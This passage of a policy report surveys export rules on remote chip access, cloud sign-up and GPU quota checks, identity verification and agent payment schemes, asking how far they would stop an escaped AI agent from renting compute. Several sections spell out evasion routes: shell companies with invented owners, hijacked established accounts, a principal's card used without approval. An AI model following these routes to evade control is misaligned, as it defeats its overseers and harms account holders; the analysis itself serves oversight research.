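Commerce first responded in May 2025, when it issued guidance for chip sellers and announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Commerce warned that sellers might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese customer's weapons or military intelligence work. It also listed warning signs and questions to ask, and told sellers to look closely at data centers of more than 10 megawatts, which is enough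 power for several thousand H100s. Sellers were supposed to consider what a whole data center was for, but the guidance didn't require anyone to identify a customer who rented one server in it.

Commerce later clarified that chips for companies headquartered in China had needed a license since before the AI Diffusion Rule. It added that legitimate data center operators could keep using chips they already had, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports.

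In January 2026 the Commerce Department published the terms on which it would let Nvidia sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved buyers in China. The terms require the company receiving the chips to "employ rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce's example of an unauthorized party is someone whom export rules already prohibit from receiving the chips. An AI agent using an unknown company's name would not be on any list of prohibited parties.

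This condition has had little practical effect so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

### Whom the November 2026 rule binds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means companies must obey it while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. One stated aim is to keep companies headquartered in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips.

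The rule requires a company to obtain a license before it sends advanced AI chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the data center supplies, or will supply, more than a set amount of compute to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Associated Press (2026) summarized the rule by its rough effect, which is that overseas data centers must identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

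If a data center in Japan, for example, orders servers, the seller must consider whether the data center has restricted customers above the limit. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so the seller can't protect itself by not asking. To show that it did not know, it must obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before it ships. So a Japanese data center that never asks its customers who owns them will find it hard to buy chips.

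The rule also covers chips that a foreign data center already has. The data center must get authorization from BIS if it later begins to supply restricted companies above the limit, even if no chip moves, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The seller must warn it of this requirement at the time of sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

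The rule also counts compute that reaches a restricted company indirectly, such as through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company or provides models to one. A data center would need to know a good deal about its customers' business to rule this out, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that existing contracts may not entitle it to that information. Under one exemption based on use, restricted companies may rent any amount of compute exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see, as long as someone files a report with BIS.

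The largest gap is for chips located in the United States. National Law Review points out that these chips have not been exported, so the rule does not by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents them. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify that customer. Currently, the seller of a server to a data center in Japan has to ask about Chinese tenants, but neither measure requires the owner of a data center in Virginia to do so.

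The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight says the rule covers the United Arab Emirates too, under separate terms, but the bureau's own summary does not mention it. In the first five countries, companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties to the sale, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. The report does not have to list everyone who rents the hardware from those end users.

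Outside this rule, export law treats ownership less consistently. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. BIS then suspended the rule, and in November 2026 its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can set up a subsidiary that is not automatically subject to the same restrictions. Commerce can add companies by name once it knows about them, as it did with the Singapore-based data center company Megaspeed on 23 November, but creating a new subsidiary takes less time than adding one to the list.

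### The limit of 758 GPUs

BIS measures compute for this purpose in total processing performance (TPP), a rating of how fast a chip can work. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, so its rating is

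1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The limit is 12,000,000, summed across all the chips that restricted companies can access. National Law Review calculates that reaching it takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. With the B300, a newer Nvidia chip rated at 54,000, it takes 223. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s.

The new limit is far lower than Egan and Heim's threshold, and it applies to capacity instead of a running total of operations, so a customer with 758 H100s exceeds it on the first day. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year and take a little over two years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. At $5 per GPU-hour, they would cost $33 million a year. Capacity is easier to check than a running total because providers know which machines they have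 assigned to each customer, and they can identify a large customer before the work is done. A capacity limit also covers customers who rent many GPUs for a short time, even if they use less compute overall than a smaller customer does in a year.

BIS also tried to prevent structuring by applying the limit across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that are physically or digitally connected, share resources and work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat them as one. Splitting rentals among several unconnected companies still seems possible, because each data center reports only on its own customers. The law firms also describe the limit slightly differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute supplied to a single restricted company, while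 Holland & Knight refers to restricted companies in the plural. On the second reading, a hundred small Chinese customers could together put a data center over the limit.

An agent on one eight-GPU server uses about 1% of the permitted capacity. It also has no headquarters, and a company it hid behind could be registered in Singapore or Ireland as easily as in China. The rule would therefore not require anyone to obtain a license because of the agent.

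It could still hinder such an agent, because the data center has to show that it is under the limit. The seller is supposed to learn whether restricted persons own or control any of the data center's customers, and the data center can't answer that without asking every customer who its owners are. If BIS enforces the provision strictly, many overseas data centers will ask even small customers about their beneficial owners, which no American law requires of providers in the United States. An agent behind a shell company would then have to name an owner, but the owner may not have to be convincing. The rule calls for "sufficient information", and a data center that wants to show it has no Chinese customers may accept a ticked box on a form. Its staff will also be looking for links to China, so they may not notice an invented owner from somewhere else.

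### An old rule with a new meaning

BIS also announced a new reading of an October 2023 control. The control requires a license to send advanced chips to any country if they are "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another restricted country. Many companies thought this covered only chips that such an entity would receive. BIS now says the control has always covered chips in someone else's data center if a restricted company bought them, even indirectly, or is their main remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's total compute.

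This reading applies to data centers of any size. A data center with 100 GPUs, 60 of them rented to one Chinese company, is far below the limit of 758 but could have needed a license for its chips since 2023. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". The claims are hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which data centers had relied on.

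More fundamentally, BIS may lack the power to regulate rented compute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of items. WilmerHale notes that the new rule seems to assert authority over a service that companies outside the US provide, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it such authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. The firm also sees signs of disagreement within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The requirement that sellers ask about a data center's customers has a clearer legal basis, because it is a condition on the export of physical chips. If a court struck down the parts of the rule that apply to data centers after the chips are delivered, data centers would still be under pressure to identify their customers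 whenever they ordered new hardware.

### Remote access and chip location in Congress

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would amend the 2018 act so that Commerce could require licenses for remote use of controlled items as well as for their export. It would remove most of the doubt about rules that lead to identity checks, though it would not set up the checks itself. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that China could "access our tech through the cloud" under existing law. In mid-November the bill had not become law, and the Associated Press reported only that it had passed the House.

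Congress may reach the same result through the annual defense bill. On 1 December 2026, Lau and colleagues described a bipartisan push to attach chip export provisions to it, supported by the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. They name four bills from which lawmakers were drawing provisions, not including the Remote Access Security Act. The latest version of one of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Lawmakers were still circulating drafts, so none of this was law.

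As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, another of the four, would give Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips be able to verify their location before they can be exported. An exporter who learned that a chip was in the wrong place, or that someone had tampered with it, would have to tell BIS. The bill leaves the method open. One common proposal is for the chip to answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. With enough servers nearby, this method can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, though it can't locate the chip precisely.

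The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, opposes the bill. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that mandating them could undermine trust in American chips. Infeasibility seems a stronger objection to precise tracking than to a rough test of distance, which needs little more than a secure key on the chip and an internet connection.

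Whether the bill would cover consumer GPUs depends on how it defines an advanced chip. The May 2025 version uses the export classifications for AI chips and the computers that contain them, which include a few of the most powerful gaming cards but not ordinary ones. Even for those few, the duty would apply only to exports, so it would not cover a card bought in an American shop and used at home. Lawmakers could also narrow the definition before passing the bill. The bill would do little about AI agents, because knowing where a chip is doesn't identify who is using it. An agent could rent a GPU in a properly licensed Malaysian data center without the chip leaving its approved location.

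### India, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

India already requires much of what Commerce proposed in 2024. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued directions on 28 April 2022 that apply to data centers, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs). These companies must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, "ownership pattern", and purpose for renting, along with the rental dates, the IP addresses used, and the email and IP address used to sign up. They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rules apply to rentals of any size and to Indian citizens as well as foreigners.

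An agent renting its first small server in India would therefore need a name that the provider could validate. If it used a company, it would also have to disclose who owns the company. But the directions do not say how to validate a name, and the provider can record whatever purpose the customer gives. ExpressVPN and several other VPN companies removed their physical servers from India in 2022 because they did not want to keep the required records, and they continued to serve Indian customers from abroad. A GPU provider could do the same, though it would cost more.

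China has the strictest rules on paper. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, forbids companies from providing network access to users who do not give their real identity. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, explicitly extends this to cloud services, server hosting and the rental of server space. Providers must also verify an account again if they detect signs of fraud. This second check is more relevant to agents, since an agent may take over a genuine account after its owner has been verified. But the account may not look fraudulent if the agent is quietly running copies of itself.

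The European Union has no general requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer, and compute providers don't have to find out who the developer is. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires cloud companies to protect their own systems. It also requires domain name registries and registrars to collect and verify the identity of people who register domains, but it has no such requirement for people who rent servers. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify the businesses that sell to consumers through them, which on a GPU marketplace could reveal who owns the hardware but not who rents it.

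Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, authorities in one EU member state can order a provider in another to hand over data about a subscriber, but they can't obtain a name the provider never recorded. A provider that wanted to collect more would have to justify it under the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. A legal duty to identify customers would justify collecting more. Without that duty, a cautious company has some reason to ask for less.

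British law is similar. The Money Laundering Regulations of 2017 impose KYC on banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and several other kinds of business, but not on cloud companies. Cloud companies' main duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 concern the security of their own services. Since November 2025, company directors have also had to verify their identity. An agent in Britain would therefore face a legally required identity check if it tried to open a bank account or set up a company, but not if it rented a server.

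## What cloud companies and chip sellers check

Where no law requires them to identify customers, cloud companies run checks to protect themselves. They check whether a customer will pay and whether they are likely to use the servers for spam, hacking or other abuse. They collect names and addresses but seldom need to confirm that a name is real. An AI agent that paid its bills and caused no visible trouble would pass most of these checks. The most likely delay would come after sign-up, when the agent asks for a GPU.

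### Opening an account

As of May 2026, the standard steps for opening an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, do not include providing an identity document. A new customer enters an email address and a password, chooses a personal or business account, gives contact details and accepts the contract. The customer then adds a payment method, confirms a billing address and types in a code that AWS sends by telephone. AWS may also present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. AWS usually activates the account within minutes, though it can take up to 24 hours, and may first email the customer to ask for more information.

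An email address proves little beyond the fact that the company can reach the customer. Telephone numbers are harder to obtain in bulk, and AWS warns that verification may fail if a number is already linked to another account, which makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts. The CAPTCHA is the only step that tests whether a human is filling in the form.

The payment card is a stronger check. AWS confirms that the card works by placing a small hold on it for three to five days. A working card also leads back to a bank that had to identify the cardholder, so the cloud company benefits somewhat from the bank's KYC without doing its own. But the card doesn't show who is using it. A thief can use a stolen card until the owner notices, and an agent can use its principal's card whether or not the principal knows about the purchase.

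AWS checks more in India, where providers must record validated names. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, a company that verifies itself with its certificate of incorporation must enter its business name exactly as it appears there. AWS can evidently check documents when it needs to, but its standard sign-up elsewhere does not require them. AWS is also testing a simpler sign-up, which was open to a limited number of customers in August 2026. According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, these customers can sign up with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login, but their accounts do not include all AWS services. AWS relies on the login company for part of the identity check, and that company may itself know little more than the customer's email address and telephone number.

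Companies also check information that customers don't enter themselves. Heim and colleagues list IP addresses, time zones, device types, language settings and web cookies among the data that providers collect. Fraud scoring combines weak signals like these into an estimate of risk, and the company then accepts the customer, refuses, or asks for more evidence. Hetzner, a German hosting company, describes some of its signals in its *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024, last updated July 2026). It asks new customers to avoid free email addresses and VPNs, because a VPN makes it harder to verify them and judge the risk. It also considers whether a first order is plausible. Orders that are expensive or contain many items may need manual approval, and Hetzner suggests that new customers start with a small cloud server or a cheap server from its auction.

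These signals will sometimes stop an agent by accident, for instance if a new account orders the most powerful server available. They also flag honest people, including those who use a VPN for privacy. A fraud score estimates how much a customer resembles past fraudsters, and a provider has very few past cases of escaped agents to compare with.

### New accounts start with no GPUs

A new AWS customer can rent an ordinary server immediately but usually not a GPU. AWS limits how many virtual processors (vCPUs) each account can run in each region. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the version for its European cloud as of August 2026, lists a default limit of five vCPUs for standard servers and zero for GPU servers. Running one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs requires a limit of 192 vCPUs, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. Customers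 request an increase on a form that includes a description of the intended use, and they need a separate request for each region. AWS also raises limits automatically as a customer uses more.

Google Cloud limits the total number of GPUs a new account can use worldwide, in addition to setting limits for each GPU model and region. It says that limits protect other users from unforeseen spikes in usage. A reply in the forum thread *Can't create instances with GPUs* quotes Google's terms as barring free-trial customers from using GPUs or requesting a higher limit. Paying may not help at first. In another thread, *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, a paying customer with a limit of zero reported that Google had refused an increase because of the account's "service usage history" and had suggested contacting the sales team. A customer in the thread guessed that Google,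 which doesn't publish its rule, looks for one or two fully paid monthly bills. Google does say that it considers a customer's history and any earlier penalties for abuse when applying a separate limit on how many projects the customer can open.

Credit risk probably explains much of this caution. At $5 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server costs $28,800 for 30 days. If the company bills at the end of the month, a fraudster with a stolen card could mine cryptocurrency until then and leave the company with the loss. A limit of zero prevents this on the first day, and a customer who has paid a few bills is less likely to do it later.

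GPU limits could hinder an agent more than a registration form does. They apply to everyone, they don't depend on anyone recognizing a forged document, and they take time to lift. An agent that had just escaped from its developer might have to run and pay for something small for weeks before it could rent hardware to copy itself onto. During that time the cloud company can observe the customer's payments and conduct, but a customer with a false name can have a good record of both. The description of intended use is an even weaker check, since the customer can write anything plausible. An agent can also avoid the wait by taking over someone else's established account, which already has a higher limit.

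Heim and Egan found in 2023 that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate. These negotiations involve people at the seller, who want to know whom they are dealing with. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes talks between the Chinese AI company Moonshot and specialist GPU clouds with data centers in Europe. One source said the talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. Another told the broadcaster CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. At this scale a customer's identity affects the terms of the deal, and an invented company would have to answer questions about its finances and plans convincingly. An agent that needs only eight GPUs would not have to negotiate or answer such questions.

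### What providers can see

Heim and colleagues sorted the data providers hold into five categories, using interviews and the privacy policies of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and three specialist GPU companies (CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack). The table summarizes their findings.

| Data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers | Yes | Much of it |
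| Billing records | Type of hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | With great difficulty, if at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by altering the work, which probably slows it down |
| Measurements inside each server | How busy the GPUs and their memory are | Some do | Partly, by altering the work, which probably slows it down |
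| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers have nothing to compare it with |

A provider knows almost exactly how many GPU-hours an account has used, but may be wrong about who owns the account. The usage figure is enough to trigger Egan and Heim's checks on large training runs, but for small customers the provider has to rely on identity information, which is the easiest to fake. Providers also design their services so that they typically can't inspect or keep customers' code and data, since customers with trade secrets or medical records would be unlikely to accept anything else.

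A customer who gives a false name may still leave a real IP address or use a card that investigators can trace after an incident. Heim and colleagues also found that providers exchange records with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. A provider that had caught an escaped agent could perhaps warn other companies through the same arrangements about the card and phone number behind the account.

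### Hetzner's identity and selfie checks

iDenfy (2026), a Lithuanian company that sells identity checks, announced on 20 March 2026 that Hetzner had adopted its software. Hetzner rents servers to customers ranging from individual developers to large companies, and the software replaces a manual registration process with several steps, The Paypers reported. The customer uploads a government identity document and takes a selfie. The software checks that the document is genuine by comparing it with more than 3,000 known types from over 200 countries and territories, and that the face in the selfie matches it. A "liveness" test looks for signs that a person is physically in front of the camera, since a fraudster could otherwise hold up a photograph. If something looks wrong, the case goes to iDenfy's human reviewers.

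This check is better suited to stopping agents than a telephone code is. Someone with a stolen passport also needs a face that matches it, so an agent would have to fake one or get a person to sit in front of the camera. The announcement does not report how often such fakes succeed, which would have to be measured in experiments.

iDenfy claims 99.8% accuracy, but The Paypers' report does not explain what the figure measures. If one applicant in 500 were a fraudster, a system that approved everybody would be 99.8% accurate. A useful test would report both the share of fraudulent applicants who pass and the share of genuine ones who fail. iDenfy also writes that Hetzner handles thousands of new registrations a month and that even a small percentage slipping through would be significant. At 5,000 registrations a month, a 0.2% error rate would mean ten wrong decisions, which could be impostors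 accepted, honest customers refused, or a mixture of both.

iDenfy's way of charging gives another reason to want an independent figure. According to The Paypers, it charges only for "approved or completed" verifications and nothing for rejected ones, so it may earn less from a fraudster it stops than from one it lets through. A reputation for missing fraud would presumably cost it far more over time.

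It is also unclear how many of Hetzner's customers go through the check. iDenfy says new customers "can complete" it during sign-up. In guidance revised four months later, Hetzner says it "may ask" for verification before it processes an order. Customers who are asked can either send a copy of an identity document or prepay with a credit card in their own name. The guidance does not mention a selfie. Prepayment protects Hetzner from unpaid bills, but it leaves identifying the customer to the bank that issued the card.

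EU law contains no general requirement for cloud companies to verify customers' identities, although The Paypers describes verification as a regulatory requirement across the hosting industry. Hosts in the EU therefore have mainly commercial reasons to check. A single fraudulent customer who sends spam or malware can get a host's IP addresses onto blocklists, which disrupts service for honest customers who share them. The hosting company netcup uses the payment company Stripe to check identity documents. As of April 2026, its reasons for rejecting a customer included an expired document, a document belonging to someone else and an address that did not match the account. It also rejected documents in Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic and several other scripts because Stripe's software can't extract the details from them, so some honest customers will fail the check.

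Published terms don't show how well these checks work. Hetzner "may" ask for verification and AWS asks Indian customers for more "if required", but neither states how often this happens. They also don't state how many customers with false identities pass. A provider can't fully know that number, because its records list the ones it never catches as legitimate. Someone could measure it by applying under identities known to be false and counting how many were accepted.

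### Specialist clouds, resellers and marketplaces

Large clouds serve many small customers, so they rely on automatic checks and restrict GPU access with a usage limit. Most of these customers never need a GPU. Neoclouds mainly sell GPUs, so a default limit of zero would turn away the customers they want. CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack collect similar kinds of personal and payment information to the large clouds, according to Heim and colleagues, who relied on the companies' 2022 privacy policies. But a privacy policy describes what a company may collect, and a company can collect a name without checking it.

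Neoclouds also have stronger reasons to accept customers, because their business depends on keeping expensive GPUs in constant use, as Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms* notes. But many sell large blocks of capacity under contract to a few customers, whom they can get to know. An agent is more likely to pass the checks at a neocloud that sells single servers by the hour than at one that signs contracts for a thousand GPUs.

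A reseller takes over part of the cloud company's relationship with the customer. For example, SoftwareOne's *AWS account setup options* says customers can open a new AWS account through its marketplace or transfer the billing of an existing one. SoftwareOne then pays AWS, so AWS learns much less from the payment about who is using the servers. SoftwareOne also takes on the risk of an unpaid bill, which gives it more reason than AWS to check the customer. Screening is no weaker if the reseller's checks are as good as AWS's, but AWS has to trust that they are.

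On peer-to-peer marketplaces, private owners rent out machines that sit in their homes or offices, while the marketplace typically runs the accounts and payments. The marketplace could identify a renter, but measuring what the GPU is doing would fall to the owner, who controls the hardware and has little reason to investigate a stranger who pays through the marketplace. The marketplace also has to check owners as well as renters, since a dishonest owner can harm a renter by copying data from the machine. Heim and colleagues limited their analysis to companies that own and operate data centers, so their table can't be applied here without changes. A rule for these marketplaces would have to name the party responsible for checking the renter, and the marketplace operator is the natural choice because it handles the money.

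### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Chip sellers deal with far fewer customers than cloud companies, and they can refuse to supply a cloud company whose own customers worry them. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia began telling data center operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, which relays a Financial Times report. The condition applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that Nvidia's sales staff passed the condition on in conversation and that it apparently did not appear in any official document.

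Accounts of the rule differ because it was unwritten. TechRadar describes it in terms of share of revenue, while Tom's Hardware refers to share of services. By 17 November, NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, was reporting that Nvidia would no longer sell to buyers who rented more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese firms. A data center that charged Chinese customers higher prices could stay within a limit based on GPUs but exceed one based on revenue. BIS said that month that a data center's chips count as being "for" its main Chinese user at the same 50% threshold, but none of these reports gives that as Nvidia's reason.

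Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half during the year and examined intermediaries more strictly, TechRadar reports. Southeast Asian providers that want to become official Nvidia cloud partners must accept tracking through its Fleet Intelligence system, according to Tom's Hardware. Such tracking can help show whether chips have gone missing, but it is still up to the cloud company to check who has rented them.

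The new US export rule soon set a stricter limit than Nvidia's 50% condition. Under that condition, a data center with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the 758 at which the rule requires a license. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report of 26 November that companies selling Nvidia chips had begun telling neoclouds to exclude Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. This goes further than the rule, but a seller that has to show it did not know about prohibited customers may find it simplest to refuse any buyer with Chinese customers. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* relays another Financial Times report that server makers including Dell and Supermicro also told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not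 let their orders ship for the time being.

This pressure gives cloud companies a strong reason to ask where their customers come from, because losing access to Nvidia's chips would hurt a neocloud more than most fines, but it does much less to establish who those customers are. Under the 51% condition, an agent using a company registered in Ireland would even have counted toward the share the data center needed. One Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States, and such a provider has little incentive to question the ones it finds.

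Retailers check even less about how a chip will be used. Amazon's store, which sells graphics cards, reviews customer accounts for compliance with sanctions and sometimes asks customers to confirm the identity of a contact in their address book, according to Amazon's *Data Requests*. Such a review can identify a person on a sanctions list, but it doesn't show whether someone bought a graphics card to play games or to run an AI agent.

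## What has been observed of AI agents as customers

People already let AI agents shop for them. Since 2025, card networks, payment companies and cloud companies have been changing their systems so that an agent can complete a checkout or a sign-up form on its own. Nearly all these arrangements leave a person or company responsible for the bill. No public record up to early December 2026 shows an agent buying compute without permission, but agents have run up bills their owners didn't expect and have used other people's servers without paying.

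### How an agent pays for its principal

An owner can let an agent pay by giving it a card number or by storing a cloud account's access key where the agent can read it. The cloud company then can't distinguish the agent's requests from the owner's. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, said in April that current systems assume a human is acting directly.

An access token is safer. The owner logs in and approves the agent, and the company gives the agent a string of characters that allows only certain actions and works until it expires or the owner cancels it. The token shows that the owner approved the agent, but not which purchases the owner intended.

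On 16 September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a way to record an owner's instructions to an agent. The instructions go into a "mandate", a digital document that the owner signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, which fails if the document is changed. AP2's website describes three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate sets the conditions under which the agent may buy while the owner is away. A cart mandate records that the owner approved specific items at a specific price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent is involved and whether the owner was present. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a simpler version with one mandate for the checkout and one for the payment. Both start "open", with a budget and conditions, and "close" when the agent has chosen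 what to buy.

Suppose a company wants eight GPUs for a weekend. At $5 per GPU-hour, 48 hours would cost $1,920. The company signs an open mandate for eight GPUs at up to $2,000, and the agent finds an offer within those terms. If the company later disputes the charge, its bank can compare it with the mandate. Cloud rental fits this scheme less well than a fixed-price purchase, because the final price depends on how long the servers run. The $2,000 limit works only if the provider switches the servers off when charges reach it, and many providers bill afterwards.

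Mastercard's companion scheme, Verifiable Intent, ties the owner to a key, often one stored on the owner's phone or computer. It shows the seller and the bank only the parts of the instruction that each needs. Google and Mastercard have given both schemes to the FIDO Alliance, whose members are still turning them into a common standard.

Sellers also need to tell a customer's agent from a malicious program. Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose on 14 October 2025, citing a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American shopping sites. Visa (2026) followed in April with a service that lets businesses accept payments from agents through a single connection. Cloud companies that adopt such schemes will have to rethink their use of CAPTCHAs, which block customers' agents as well as malicious programs.

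Card payments can be traced to a bank that identified the cardholder, but payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, may not be. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a payment protocol called x402 in May 2025. Under x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent's wallet pays, and the website delivers, all without an account. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes the wallets that Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, plans to offer for such payments. The owner will put money in a main wallet and give each agent a smaller one with an allowance, a maximum payment and a list of approved sellers.

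The agent can tell the seller who it belongs to, but doesn't have to. Papper compares unidentified agents to VPN users, who aren't necessarily untrustworthy but have to do more to prove themselves. Cloudflare will still know which account holder funded the wallet. A seller that accepts x402 payments from any wallet may know only the buyer's wallet address, and has no customer account in which to record a name. For now this matters little for GPUs, because Cloudflare is planning for purchases of data, articles and AI output, some costing only a few cents.

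### Accounts that agents can open

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare began letting agents open ordinary accounts through a process it designed with the payment company Stripe (Cloudflare, 2026). The agent's owner logs in to Stripe and gives the agent a task, such as building a website. The agent chooses a Cloudflare service from a catalog. Stripe vouches for the owner's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account for the owner and issues a token for the agent to use. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. A human must accept Cloudflare's terms of service and, if Stripe has no payment method on file, add one.

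Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider unless the owner raises the limit. At $5 per GPU-hour, $100 would rent an eight-GPU server for two and a half hours.

This is close to the light check that Egan and Heim mentioned, in which a provider establishes only that somebody is responsible for an account. But its reliability depends on what Stripe knows about the owner. Cloudflare also invites other companies to take Stripe's place, and the main requirement it mentions is that they have signed-in users. Some of those companies may know little more about a user than an email address.

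Cloudflare later removed even this step for short jobs. An agent can now put a program online without signing up, as Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. The program runs for 60 minutes, and then Cloudflare deletes the temporary account unless a human has claimed it by logging in or registering, which makes it permanent. During that hour, Cloudflare may not know who the agent is working for.

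The direct risk seems small, since the service runs lightweight web programs and isn't suited to running a large model. The reasoning behind it is more worrying for anyone who hopes that providers will adopt KYC voluntarily. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that an agent that gets stuck at a sign-up page may take its work to another company. Agents can also get stuck at identity checks, so a provider that competes for their business has a reason to avoid them.

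### What Know Your Agent schemes prove

A mandate records what an owner allowed an agent to do. Know Your Agent (KYA) schemes add evidence of who the owner is. Most public information about these schemes comes from the companies that sell them.

Sumsub, an identity-verification company, looks for signs that a program is operating an account and then estimates the risk. According to Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, the company can ask for a liveness test at sensitive moments, such as when someone opens an account, changes who controls it or requests a large payout. Sumsub claims to be the first to tie agents to verified humans at scale. It also says its test keeps out deepfakes, but offers no error rates to support this.

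Another vendor, VeryAI, uses palm scans. According to Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users*, an owner reviews what an agent may do and confirms it by scanning their palm in the company's app. The agent receives a signed credential, and websites can check with VeryAI whether a verified human owns the agent. If the agent attempts a payment or another sensitive action, the owner is notified and has to scan again. VeryAI claims this creates an "unbreakable chain of accountability".

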